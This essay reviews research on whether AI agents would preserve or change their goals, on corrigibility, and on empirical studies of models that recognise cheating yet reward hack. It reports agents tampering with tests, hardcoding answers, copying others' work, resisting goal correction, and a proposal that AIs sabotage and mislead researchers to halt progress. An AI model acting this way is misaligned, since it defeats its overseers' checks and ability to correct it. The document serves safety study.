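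*V* = E[*u*<sub>1</sub> + γ*u*<sub>2</sub> + γ<sup>2</sup>*u*<sub>3</sub> + …]

They compare three ways of calculating this total.

| Type of agent | Goal it uses to judge the future | Does it foresee how a change will affect its behaviour? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have by then | Makes no difference | Gives itself a goal that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | No | Has no preference, so may damage itself by accident |
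| Realistic | Its present goal | Yes | Makes only harmless changes |

Their example is an agent that earns reward by playing chess through a text interface. The agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score of 1. A hedonistic agent uses the bug because doing so raises its total to the highest possible value, 1 + γ + γ<sup>2</sup> + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. A realistic agent doesn't use the bug because it foresees that its future self would stop trying to win.

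The proof for realistic agents starts with an agent that acts optimally by its original goal. It will not choose a next policy that would do worse by that goal in any situation it might meet, because that choice would itself be a suboptimal action. Its next policy is therefore optimal too, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. Hibbard proved a related result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011): an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict improvement will not choose to change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues showed that realistic agents make only harmless changes however they break ties.

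This gives some support to the hope that capable AIs will avoid known failures. People have long worried that an AI might rewrite its own goal into something trivial, and an agent that plans realistically would have good reason not to. But by the same reasoning, it would resist its designers if they had given it the wrong goal and wanted to correct that goal. It would also have reason to switch off its learning if its designers meant its goal to develop as it learned about human values.

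The theorem also covers only changes to the agent's own goal or policy. Everitt and colleagues point out that it does not rule out the agent altering the chess program to report a high reward. Omohundro's chess robot would gain from such tampering if its utility were the number in an internal register of games won, since it could simply increase the number, but not if its utility were winning actual games. A realistic agent whose utility is the number in the register would protect that goal from change and go on reward hacking.

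### How conflicting values settle

Everitt's agents start with one consistent utility function. An AI with conflicting goals would first have to resolve the conflict, and it could lose some of its values in the process. Stuart Armstrong discusses this risk in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*. Someone who wants a consistent morality adjusts their principles and judgements until they no longer want to change them. Armstrong calls this a self-referential convergence criterion, because the morality being adjusted is also the standard for deciding when to stop. The result can meet this criterion without resembling the values the person began with.

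He argues that errors are likely to end the process too early. Suppose someone is trying to balance preserving human cultures against individual freedom. This is complicated, and dropping one of the two values makes it much easier. The remaining values are then consistent, so nothing prompts the person to go back, and the lost value is unlikely to return. A commenter gives the historical example of Westerners, who generally care less than they once did about honouring their ancestors. Doing so is roughly consistent with their other values, but it was burdensome and the ancestors could not insist on it.

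Armstrong lists several kinds of remedy: designers could reduce errors in the process, specify the right values in advance, keep the AI close to its starting point, or learn what bad results look like and steer away from them. He has also suggested requiring the final values to be about as complex as human ones, which would rule out some of the easy simplifications. Designers would have to build in all these protections themselves, because an AI that had already settled on simpler values would see nothing wrong with those values.

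Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) apply a similar argument to AI systems in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect AIs to eventually be able to redesign themselves, which today's systems cannot do, and then to fix whatever they consider a flaw. Some people become kinder as they grow wiser, but a serial killer who became more intelligent and disciplined would probably become more dangerous. An AI with one drive that leads it to inflame users' psychosis and another that leads it to hallucinate might have to reconcile the two using its other drives, which need not include kindness.

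An AI's repairs to itself could also remove something good. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that happens to have something like human curiosity. On reflection, it might replace this with a more efficient calculation of how useful new information would be. That would be an improvement by the AI's own standards, though people might think it had lost one of its better qualities.

This argument is strongest for an AI that starts with no concern for people. The authors accept that when people resolve an inner conflict between spite and harmony, the wiser ones may tend towards harmony, but they deny that an AI would have the same two sides to reconcile. Language models learn from human writing, so they might acquire more of this human pattern than the authors allow. If so, the result would depend on which tendencies prevailed when the AI reflected, and we could not predict that from the authors'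 argument.

### The case that an AI will help to correct itself

The agents discussed so far have fixed goals, such as making paperclips or winning at chess. In *Corrigibility* (2017), the AI researcher Paul Christiano instead proposes building AIs that act on their overseer's short-term preferences, including preferences about the AI itself. If the overseer presses the off switch, such an AI turns off because the overseer wants it to. Christiano calls an AI corrigible if it helps the people in charge of it find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control.

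This kind of agent satisfies the rule and still accepts correction. Its utility depends on what its overseer wants, and it knows that it may be wrong about this. Suppose an AI assistant believes that its user likes long reports, and the user tries to change this setting. An AI whose goal was to write long reports would expect the change to lower its utility, but one that was trying to write what the user wanted would expect the change to raise it. Omohundro treated agents with preferences about their own utility functions as an oddity, but Christiano expects that powerful AIs will typically have such preferences, as people do.

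From this, Christiano draws the stronger conclusion that a range of starting points would lead to much the same acceptable result. He argues that an agent that understands its overseer's preferences only roughly can still predict that the overseer would like it to understand them better. It will therefore help to make itself, and any AI it builds, more corrigible. Christiano compares this range to a basin of attraction, and designers would only need to start the AI somewhere inside it.

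A small model, which is not in his essay, shows what this requires. Let *e* be the error in the AI's goals, measured in some suitable unit. Each round of improvement leaves a fraction *r* of the old error and adds a new error *d*:

*e*<sub>next</sub> = *r* × *e* + *d*

If *r* is 0.5 and *d* is 1, an initial error of 10 shrinks to 6, then 4, then 3, and approaches 2. If *r* is 1.1, the same error grows to 12, then 14.2. Christiano claims that *r* is below 1 for a roughly corrigible AI. A paperclip maximiser that protects its goal would keep *r* at 1 or above however intelligent it became.

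Christiano's argument has several conditions. First, the AI has to serve its overseer's preferences directly. If it cooperated only because it thought they had the same long-term goals, a slight difference between those goals could turn them into adversaries. Second, the AI has to predict what its overseer would object to. Christiano considers this fairly easy, because judging whether a proposed action would mislead someone is simpler than inventing a clever deception, and a more intelligent AI should judge better. Third, no single change may move the AI so far from corrigibility that it no longer corrects its own flaws. He accepts that some small changes to a mind would do this, and that learned corrigibility could fail in unfamiliar situations. His main proposal for unfamiliar situations is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the system fail and train it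 on them.

*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* claims that AIs designed to learn human values will converge on them if they start close enough, and suggests that the same may hold for any sufficiently capable agent whose goals are close enough. It argues that an AI with good intentions and enough information can work out its remaining errors or learn of them from argument. On this view, intelligence helps an AI correct its flaws only if it already has good intentions.

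Another approach would remove the AI's motive to resist changes to its goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that goals concerned only with the next step are often corrigible, but that agents with these goals perform worse. It describes a way to make nearly any goal corrigible with no loss of performance. The method judges the agent by the reward it predicts it would receive if it could prevent updates to its goal at no cost, so the agent gains nothing by actually preventing them. If the method works as intended, people will have removed the failure through their choice of goal, without the AI having to foresee it.

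### Objections to the basin of attraction

Yudkowsky argued that nobody should rely on corrigibility unless its central principle is simple enough for people to formalise and check. He warned that an AI might seem corrigible while it is less capable than humans, then behave in extreme ways when it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the principle. Christiano replied that corrigibility would be part of how the AI reasons, rather than a principle it would reconsider. They disagreed about how such an AI would work internally, and neither had an example.

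A 2025 essay, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, argues that the process of correction will stall once the visible flaws are fixed. It compares AI developers to engineers who can test a cargo ship only on a lake but have to promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The engineers will soon fix every leak they can see. Most of the remaining work is to predict the effects of salt, waves and age, which requires a theory because the engineers can't observe those effects on the lake. The storm corresponds to the point at which an AI has completed several large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does.

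The essay uses human psychology to illustrate errors that might stay hidden until then. Someone may behave well because they imagine what a respected mentor would think. As they learn the mentor's blind spots, they can find ways to do things the mentor would not notice but would reject on reflection. Someone else may follow good habits until they examine them and decide some are not worth keeping. Neither is lying beforehand. Similarly, an AI might sincerely want to report its flaws but have nothing to report, because it, like its developers, can only guess what it would want after such a change.

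In terms of the model above, the essay claims that *r* is below 1 only for errors that someone can detect. Like Cold Takes, it argues that training against a visible error may only hide it. Better tools for looking inside models would help, and the essay accepts that every problem fixed improves the odds, but it still concludes that the approach is almost certain to fail. The writer bases that estimate on their own attempts to list design flaws that would pass every available test, and acknowledges that such a search can turn up many implausible ones. The essay makes a good case that some errors would survive, but a much weaker case that failure is nearly certain.

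Wei Dai's *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) argues that even a perfectly corrigible AI would converge on what its overseer wants, and the overseer may be mistaken. They might give too much weight to a current ideology, refuse to hear arguments against their moral beliefs or choose advisers who always agree with them. Christiano's argument would then need a second basin, in which people and AI together move from distorted human values towards better ones. Dai adds that if this second basin exists, it would also help designers who try to teach an AI human values directly, so corrigibility would lose some of its advantage. One commenter thinks a basin probably exists but may be wide in some directions and very narrow in others.

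In the discussion of *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, an earlier post by Dai from 2019, one participant argued that a corrigible AI could help its overseer think better. The overseer could tell the AI to be careful about influencing their values, and the two could work on the hard questions together. Dai answered that an AI that was poor at philosophy might be little help with this while greatly accelerating technology, which would leave even less time to think. A comment on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* suggests that the AIs could avoid the problem if they realised they were bad at philosophy, saw what this implied and supported a pause. The commenter thinks they will probably lack this self-knowledge too, although that may be somewhat easier to fix. Being bad at philosophy makes it harder for an AI to notice that it is bad at philosophy, so it is unlikely to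 find this flaw by itself.

### Whether an AI would risk building a smarter one

An AI that builds a more capable successor faces much the same problem its own designers faced, because the new system might not share its builder's goals. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a capable AI would foresee this and hold back from building one. His argument directly applies the idea that an AI will avoid failures that people can already describe. It also avoids the usual difficulty of explaining why an AI would want to avoid a failure, because a successor with different goals would be a failure by the AI's own standards.

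Salib explains why an AI may fail to give its successor the same goal, even if it trains the successor with the same reward. Suppose developers rewarded an AI for making paperclips and it came to value bending metal into the shape of a clip. It trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting clips in moulds is faster and earns more reward, so it comes to value casting. The successor makes more paperclips, but the first AI would see this as a disaster because it values bending metal. Salib cites an experiment in which a program earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one. There were always more chests than keys in training, so the program learned to collect every key. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it went on collecting keys that it could not use.

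Exact copies would share the AI's goals, but if it valued only metal that it bent itself, every copy would be a competitor. Salib accepts that faster hardware carries less risk, though he suspects that a mind running much faster might also develop new priorities. In an online reply, Salib (writing as petersalib) says that editing its own code would not help either, because the edited AI might have different goals and would then refuse to change back. He doubts that the original AI could stop just before its values drifted unless it could already read its own goals in its parameters.

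Salib considers the order in which an AI might become able to improve itself, recognise the danger of doing so, and align an improved version with its own goals. There are six possible orders. In the three where the AI can align a successor before it recognises the danger, it has no reason to stop and will improve itself as far as it can. In the other three, it stops at some point until it has solved alignment. Salib thinks the AI will most likely recognise the danger first, then become able to improve itself, and only later solve alignment. He reasons that most people can understand the danger, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicted that progress would pause for a time at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

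Under the rule for adopting a change, an AI that foresees the danger might still take the risk. Suppose the paperclip maker expects 100 million clips if it stays as it is, 1,000 million if it builds a successor that shares its goal, and none if the successor does not. If the chance of success is *p*, building yields an expected 1,000 × *p* million clips, so the AI builds if *p* is above 10%. It might do better still to wait and raise *p* through research, which is the pause that Salib expects. But if its developers are about to replace it with a model of their own, staying as it is may yield only 5 million clips, and it should then build if *p* is above 0.5%.

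Many AI developers say that advanced AI could be catastrophic but keep building it, partly because they expect their competitors to build it anyway. Salib thinks AIs might coordinate better, because there may be only a few of them at first, some may be copies of one another, and they might be able to prove their plans by showing each other their code. He suggests that they could even stop humans from building better models by corrupting data, adding bugs to code and misleading researchers with false results. He presents this as possible protection against superintelligence, but it would require AIs to deceive and sabotage the people who are supposed to control them.

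Events since 2024 have weakened one part of the case. Salib noted then that GPT-4 could explain why a smarter AI might be dangerous to a weaker one, but did not yet seem very good at machine-learning research. Newer models can describe the danger at least as well, yet they still help build their own successors. They may lack the lasting goals that Salib assumes, or training may have made them willing to help with whatever developers ask. Developers also decide when to train the next model, so their AIs have had little chance to impose a pause.

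### Aligning each successor in turn

A more hopeful proposal is that AIs will solve the problem one generation at a time. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* includes this in its general plan, which uses today's AIs to help make the next ones safe. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay from September 2025, describes how this might work. Developers first train agents that reliably follow instructions on research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months. They then ask these agents to create a system that people can trust with 24-month tasks, and that system creates the next, so each generation has to align only a slightly more capable one.

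The weaker AI needs a way to check the stronger one. The essay suggests that many 12-month agents could work together to grade a single 24-month agent. They could also test it using information they withhold from it. For example, they could collect difficult forecasting questions from historical records, hide the answers and score the new agent against them, even though they could not have answered the questions themselves.

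The essay describes "a basin of instruction following", in which AIs that follow instructions in some situations build AIs that follow them in more. Without this tendency, errors could accumulate from one handover to the next, as they do over the steps of a long task. The proposal therefore works best if each generation corrects some of the errors it inherited, which is also Christiano's condition.

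In a passage of their book that the essay quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to solve this problem would have to be smarter than humanity's geniuses, and that it would be too dangerous to trust until someone had solved the problem. The essay replies that thousands of agents, each capable of a year's work, might be enough, and that none would need to be a genius. It argues that there is no strong reason to expect these agents to rebel, since developers would have trained them on very similar tasks, but acknowledges that they might already be scheming.

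This hope is hard to combine with Salib's. If aligning a slightly smarter AI is easy, an AI with bad goals can do it too, and then has no reason to stop improving itself. If it is hard, such an AI may hold back, but a trustworthy one will also struggle to build a trustworthy successor. Salib answers that if alignment were easy, people would probably solve it soon themselves. That would help only if they did so before an AI with bad goals began improving itself.

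Commenters on the 2025 essay objected that it assumes its conclusion by starting with an AI that people can already trust. One recalled a simulated robot hand that learned to appear to hold a ball because the graders could not tell the difference. An argument that a successor is safe could fool its graders in the same way. The essay's author replied that people need to check only the first generation, which would not be much smarter than they are. Another commenter pointed out that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, still cheated on programming tasks that take an hour. A simple program can detect that an agent has changed the tests, but no similar check exists for whether the agent's changes to another AI have made that AI more likely to follow instructions or better at avoiding oversight.

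## Models that recognise cheating and cheat anyway

Current training can reward a model for a failure that it would condemn if asked. Since 2025, researchers have documented many agents that accurately describe a cheat and then use it, and have proposed several explanations.

### How a score reinforces what a model would condemn

Suppose developers train the billing agent on a problem with a faulty test, so that every correct program fails. The agent makes ten attempts. Nine fix the program properly and score 0, while one adds a line that returns the date the faulty test expects and scores 1. A common form of reinforcement learning compares each attempt with the average for its group, which here is 0.1. In simplified form:

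advantage = score − average score

The cheating attempt has an advantage of 0.9 and each honest attempt has an advantage of −0.1, so training makes the steps of the cheating attempt more likely and those of the honest attempts less likely. If five of the next ten attempts cheat, each of those five has an advantage of 0.5, and training moves the agent further toward cheating. Once all ten attempts cheat, every advantage is zero and the agent stops changing.

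The agent's opinion of cheating does not affect this calculation. It may have learned in pre-training that programmers disapprove of special-case code, and its answers about cheating can still reflect that because nobody is scoring them.

In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two small models trained on coding problems with editable tests eventually cheated in 99.9% and 78.9% of cases. By then they could solve fewer than 2% of the problems correctly. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four models with prompts that described three ways to cheat. Some prompts requested the cheats and others prohibited them. The prohibitions delayed and reduced cheating but did not prevent it. One model kept identifying the methods as reward hacks while describing its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking.

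*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measured specification gaming, another name for reward hacking, in four open models before and after reinforcement learning, using eight settings. Training raised the rate by 32% to 170%, depending on the model. The average rise was 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere. Part of the increase reflects greater ability, because before training some models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

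### OpenAI's o3

The best-known case of a model that recognised its own cheating comes from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). METR, which tests what AI agents can do, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring system would check the program's output against a correct answer. The program o3 wrote searched the computer's memory for the answer the scoring system had already calculated, and returned that. It also disabled a step needed for accurate timing, so that it appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

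METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its cheating did fit the user's intention. METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on a general set of software tasks, but *Every Model Cheats* (2026) gives METR's figure for research-engineering tasks as over 30%. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on the research tasks because it could see the whole scoring program, or because the tasks were harder.

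METR also tried adding instructions to one research task, running each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and o3 still cheated in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 48% to 85%.

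METR cautions that the research scenario was somewhat contrived, and that o3 may have realised this and behaved differently than it would with real stakes. METR also reran cases where OpenAI's systems blocked a prompt, and notes that the results understate the problem if those systems blocked cheating runs more often than others.

METR paid people to attempt its tasks and paid them more for better scores, so they also had a reason to cheat. METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. But people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which a few did. METR accepts that people might behave more like the models if only the cleverer methods were open to them.

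### Shortcuts hidden in the data

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a kind of cheating that does not involve tampering with the scoring program. The researchers gave each agent training data, a public test set and a program that scored its predictions on that set, and told it to get the best score it could in the time available. They had planted shortcuts in the task, and they kept back a second test set on which those shortcuts did not work. An agent that had found a real pattern would score about as well on the second set, while one that had relied on a shortcut would score much worse.

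In one task, every row of data belonged to an entity, such as a customer, and the same entities appeared in the training data and the public test. The number to predict had three parts:

*y* = signal from the features + offset for the entity + noise

The signal and the offset each supplied about 40% of the variance, and the noise supplied about 20%. An honest model can learn only the signal, which leaves 60% of the variance unexplained and gives a typical error of √0.6, or about 0.77 standard deviations. An agent can do better by averaging the four training values for the same entity. The average captures both the signal and the offset, which reduces the error to about √0.25, or 0.5. In the hidden test every entity is new, so the agent has no training values to average.

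In another task, each row of the public test had four near-copies in the training data with the same answer. An agent could find the closest match and copy its answer, but the hidden test had no such copies. The labels in the remaining task were coin flips, so an honest agent should have reported that it could do no better than 50%. An agent could score higher on the public test by fitting its predictions to that test's labels, which were in a file it could open, but the instructions forbade using them except through the scoring program.

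Seven agents attempted 180 runs each. Two of the models also served as judges, and on average they classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. A third judge, unrelated to any of the agents, classed 59.5% that way. The rate was 82.5% on the task with repeated entities, 72.5% on the task with near-copies and 16.3% on the coin flips.

Some of these cases are not deliberate cheating. The judges were told to count a solution as reward hacking even if it came from ordinary attempts to improve the score. In half of the runs, the agents also received no warning about shortcuts. Averaging a customer's past values is a sensible way to forecast if the same customers will return, and the prompt in those runs did not say that they wouldn't.

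The other runs are better evidence because their prompt named the shortcuts and warned against them. An improvement did not count if it seemed to depend on duplication, entity overlap or a similar weakness in the data, and agents were to reject any such solution and report the problem. The warning cut the rate of reward hacking only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

| Agent | Cheated without warning | Cheated with warning | Cheating runs that showed any awareness | Cheating runs that questioned the method's validity |
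|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 20.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% | 100.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 98.9% | 19.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% | 41.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% | 93.4% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% | 89.8% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% | 88.4% | 1.1% |
| All agents | 60.2% | 54.0% | 92.4% | 16.6% |

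Six of the seven agents showed some awareness of the problem in most of their cheating runs, but the awareness was often slight. In 42.7% of all cheating runs, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful method. In another 33.0%, it mentioned only a general worry that its solution might not work on new data. In 16.6% (113 of 681), it questioned the method's validity, and these are the clear cases of an agent recognising a cheat and submitting it anyway.

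The warning affected what agents wrote more than what they did. Prasad and colleagues matched runs that differed only in whether the prompt contained the warning. Among pairs in which the agent cheated both times, it questioned the method's validity in 9.7% of runs without the warning and 26.5% of runs with it. They also asked some agents to label each experiment valid, invalid or unsure, and never to keep one they had labelled invalid. Among runs that recorded at least one experiment, agents cheated in 56.3% of those with this step and 55.6% of those without it.

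The agents did not cheat in 42.9% of runs. Many of these were coin-flip runs, and without that task the cheating rate rises to 77.5%. Kimi's low figures are also misleading, because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. GPT-5.4 gives more reason for optimism, because its cheating rate fell by 24.4 percentage points with the warning, far more than chance would explain. The same agent also cheated in some runs and not in others on the same kind of task, so cheating was a tendency that a prompt could sometimes change.

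### When a prohibition works

Prohibitions worked considerably better in the May 2026 study by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. In one of its settings, a model handled a day's sales emails and could reach its quarterly quota only by recording an invalid sale, such as one made by a colleague. Telling the model not to do this brought the cheating rate close to zero. Across all eight settings, prohibitions lowered the average cheating rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had rarely cheated without one.

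These prohibitions named the exact act, such as hard-coding the expected answers to tests. A model told "do not record invalid sales" only has to check whose sale it is. The warning in the data experiment also named the shortcuts, but an agent still had to work out that its own averaging method was a case of "entity overlap". In most runs where the agent ignored the warning, it never described its method as invalid, so in some of them it may not have recognised that it was cheating. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect prohibitions to work less well in real use, where nobody can list every exploit beforehand.

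The type of task matters too. In the May study's coding settings, where reinforcement learning had increased cheating most, even the exact prohibitions made only a modest difference. METR's tasks and the data experiment both involved programming, so their weak results conflict less with the May study than they seem to from the headline figures.

Some newer models cheat much less when given a warning that doesn't name any particular way to cheat. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted ways to cheat in assignments from ten fields, such as mathematics, writing and software engineering, where the context made clear that agents should do their own work. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt cut GPT-6 Astra's average cheating score from 47.4% to 2.8% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 46.0% to 13.1%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell only from 74.9% to 58.9%, and a request to do its own work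 raised it to 79.6%.

An agent may also cheat because it has no acceptable way to stop. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested eight models on nine coding problems whose tests were defective. Without intervention, the models cheated in 23.6% of runs. A brief instruction against cheating reduced this to 16.9%, and a written policy that named the forbidden acts reduced it to 9.7%. When agents had both the policy and a tool for reporting faulty tests, the rate was 5.3%, and six of the eight models never cheated. The agents solved about as many problems as before, so they were not simply giving up. The study used only nine problems, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

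In the data experiment, agents could report a problem in their final summary, but their instructions also told them to keep improving the score until time ran out. The honest solution would have left them with a worse score, which may help explain why that warning had so little effect. It does not explain why o3 cheated even though it had been told not to and could say that its plan was not what the user wanted. Models differ in how much weight they give such instructions, even when they understand them.

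### Changing what a model says about cheating

If a model's beliefs about cheating governed its behaviour, developers could change the behaviour by changing the beliefs. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested whether changing a model's beliefs could stop cheating from leading to wider bad behaviour. Models that learn to cheat on coding problems can also become more deceptive or harmful in unrelated situations. Developers can often prevent this by telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but not to behave badly in general. Jose and Stastny asked whether they could implant the same message beforehand, to protect a model during later training that they did not control.

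Researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke more favourably of reward hacking, defended this view in debates and judged its own cheating more leniently. The researchers next trained it with reinforcement learning on coding problems with faulty tests until it cheated nearly every time.

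The four models that had read the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of harmful behaviour, higher than five models that had learned to cheat without the documents, which scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that received the message in their prompts during training scored about as low as models that had never learned to cheat.

The experiment implanted the belief that cheating is acceptable, so it cannot show whether a firm belief that cheating is wrong would prevent cheating. It does show that a model can give consistent answers about reward hacking and still respond to later training in a way those answers would not predict. The researchers suggest that the documents changed the model's stated views but did not break the link it had learned in pre-training between cheating and bad behaviour. Another set of documents, which linked reward hacking with a particular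 style of ethical reasoning, did influence the results of later training. Jose and Stastny used one model and relatively little text, and they accept that training on a larger scale might work better.

### Repeated failure

An agent may begin honestly and cheat only after many attempts have failed. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for a sign of this inside three open models. They had the models write stories in which an everyday task, such as tuning a piano, went either well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. They then subtracted the models' average internal activity for the stories where the task went well from the average for those where it went badly, and called the resulting pattern "task badness".

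The pattern grew stronger the more times a model was told that its code had failed, and levelled off after about ten failures. In Qwen3.6-27B, it also rose over the ten turns before the model tampered with a test, and fell afterwards. Runs without cheating showed almost no rise. But no particular level led to cheating, since 73% of the honest runs at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated.

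The researchers then altered the pattern directly. On a coding task with contradictory tests, Qwen normally cheated in 97% of runs. Subtracting a moderate amount of task badness cut this to 39%, while subtracting a random pattern made no difference. On another task, adding task badness raised the rate from 41% to 87%. Throughout this range, the model recognised that the tests were impossible to satisfy. The changes affected how long it kept trying honest solutions before it tampered with a test.

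This is some of the strongest evidence that recognition alone does not determine what an agent does, because the researchers changed the behaviour without removing the recognition. But their changes were about ten times larger than the natural rise, so task badness probably explains only part of ordinary cheating. Subtracting still more eliminated cheating but damaged the model's judgement. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that a failing test had passed.

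Results were weaker in the other two models. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was high in failing runs whether or not the model went on to cheat. Subtracting it reduced cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it had no clear effect. In Gemma-4-31B, subtracting it reduced cheating on the impossible coding task but not on a business assignment in which the model could open a competitor's work. The instructions were unclear about whether this was allowed. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that task badness matters mainly when a model knows it is breaking a rule.

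### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams, where one agent's cheat can influence the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with coding problems that each had a faulty test. The instructions told agents not to alter tests or write special cases for them, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of the agents that saw a cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

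The acceptance may have acted as permission. One sentence saying that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat. When Vaid removed the sentence and gave team agents an empty record, only 4 of 68 cheated. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

But agents could also learn a working method from the record, and 68% is still a high rate for a cheat that an audit had rejected. In a further test, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats still cheated. Permission and method therefore both seem to matter. Neither would much affect an agent that treated the original rule as binding. Claude Opus 5.5 behaved like such an agent, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

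Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours and nothing was marked as accepted. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the next problem, no agent cheated. Cheating persisted longer within a single conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record the first time.

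Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. In the networks, they kept the cheating rate to 12% instead of 30%. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about a cheat with no label, but 82% did so if the cheat was already marked as accepted in the record.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, so they give little evidence of how often a first cheat would arise in ordinary work. The ranking of models may also not hold elsewhere. Vaid notes that in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

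### Misunderstanding, play, habit and indifference

Unclear instructions account for some of the cheating. Phan and colleagues repeated an earlier test in which an agent played chess on a computer where it could reach a chess engine. The original prompt said that the test measured the agent's ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which no language model could do unaided. When they changed one sentence to refer to playing other players, GPT-6 Astra's use of the engine fell from 90% of games to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to zero. But ambiguity cannot explain why agents cheated in Vaid's experiments, where the instructions listed the forbidden acts, or why o3 cheated when its instructions told it not to.

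METR suggests that models may see its tests as a game in which finding an unusual solution is part of the challenge. This would explain how a model could sincerely condemn cheating in general and still cheat in a test. It fits less well with the 14 runs in which o3 cheated on what its prompt described as real research, unless o3 realised the description was false. Phan and colleagues found that agents cheated in 74.6% of the runs in which they wrote that someone might be testing their honesty, compared with 62.3% of the other runs. An agent that saw the exercise as a game about scores might ignore that suspicion, but one that understood it as a test of honesty would have had good reason to behave well.

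The evidence for habits formed in training is more direct. On one of METR's programming tasks, o3 often wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist. This didn't help it, but we would expect it to do this if searching for answers had earned rewards before. Such habits can depend on particular cues. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models learned to cheat almost every time when the training prompt contained a certain sentence, and almost stopped when the researchers removed it.

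*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) instead interprets cheating in games as deliberate. The models acknowledged the rules before breaking them, and once a model had cheated, it almost always did so again. The acknowledgements are good evidence that the models knew the rules, but the repetition tells us less about whether the cheating was deliberate, because a habit would produce it too.

These models seem to give some weight to the user's intention, but a high score, repeated failure or another agent's example can outweigh it. Complete indifference to what users want would make it hard to explain why the cheating varied so much. In the tests by Phan and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 62% of mathematical research runs but never in software engineering. GPT-6 Astra cheated in every run of simple computation that it had to do without code, yet adding two words to the prompt almost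 eliminated its cheating overall. Reinforcement learning could produce partial indifference by rewarding the cheats that worked, so habit and partial indifference may be two descriptions of the same result.

One run by Claude Opus 5 is difficult to explain as a misunderstanding. The model had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its abilities, and a checking program had rejected seven of its designs. It then searched for a colleague's submission. It wrote that using this work would misrepresent its abilities and that "I shouldn't look at or copy it", but it opened the file with its next command.

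## How well models predict their own behaviour and success

To take precautions against cheating, an agent would have to predict that it was likely to fail at the task by honest means and that it would then be likely to cheat. Researchers have mostly tested these two kinds of prediction separately.

### Asking models how they would behave

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran nine evaluations of behaviour such as reward hacking, lying under pressure, demographic bias and breaking company policy. Their twelve entries were six smaller models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered both with and without a separate stage of reasoning.

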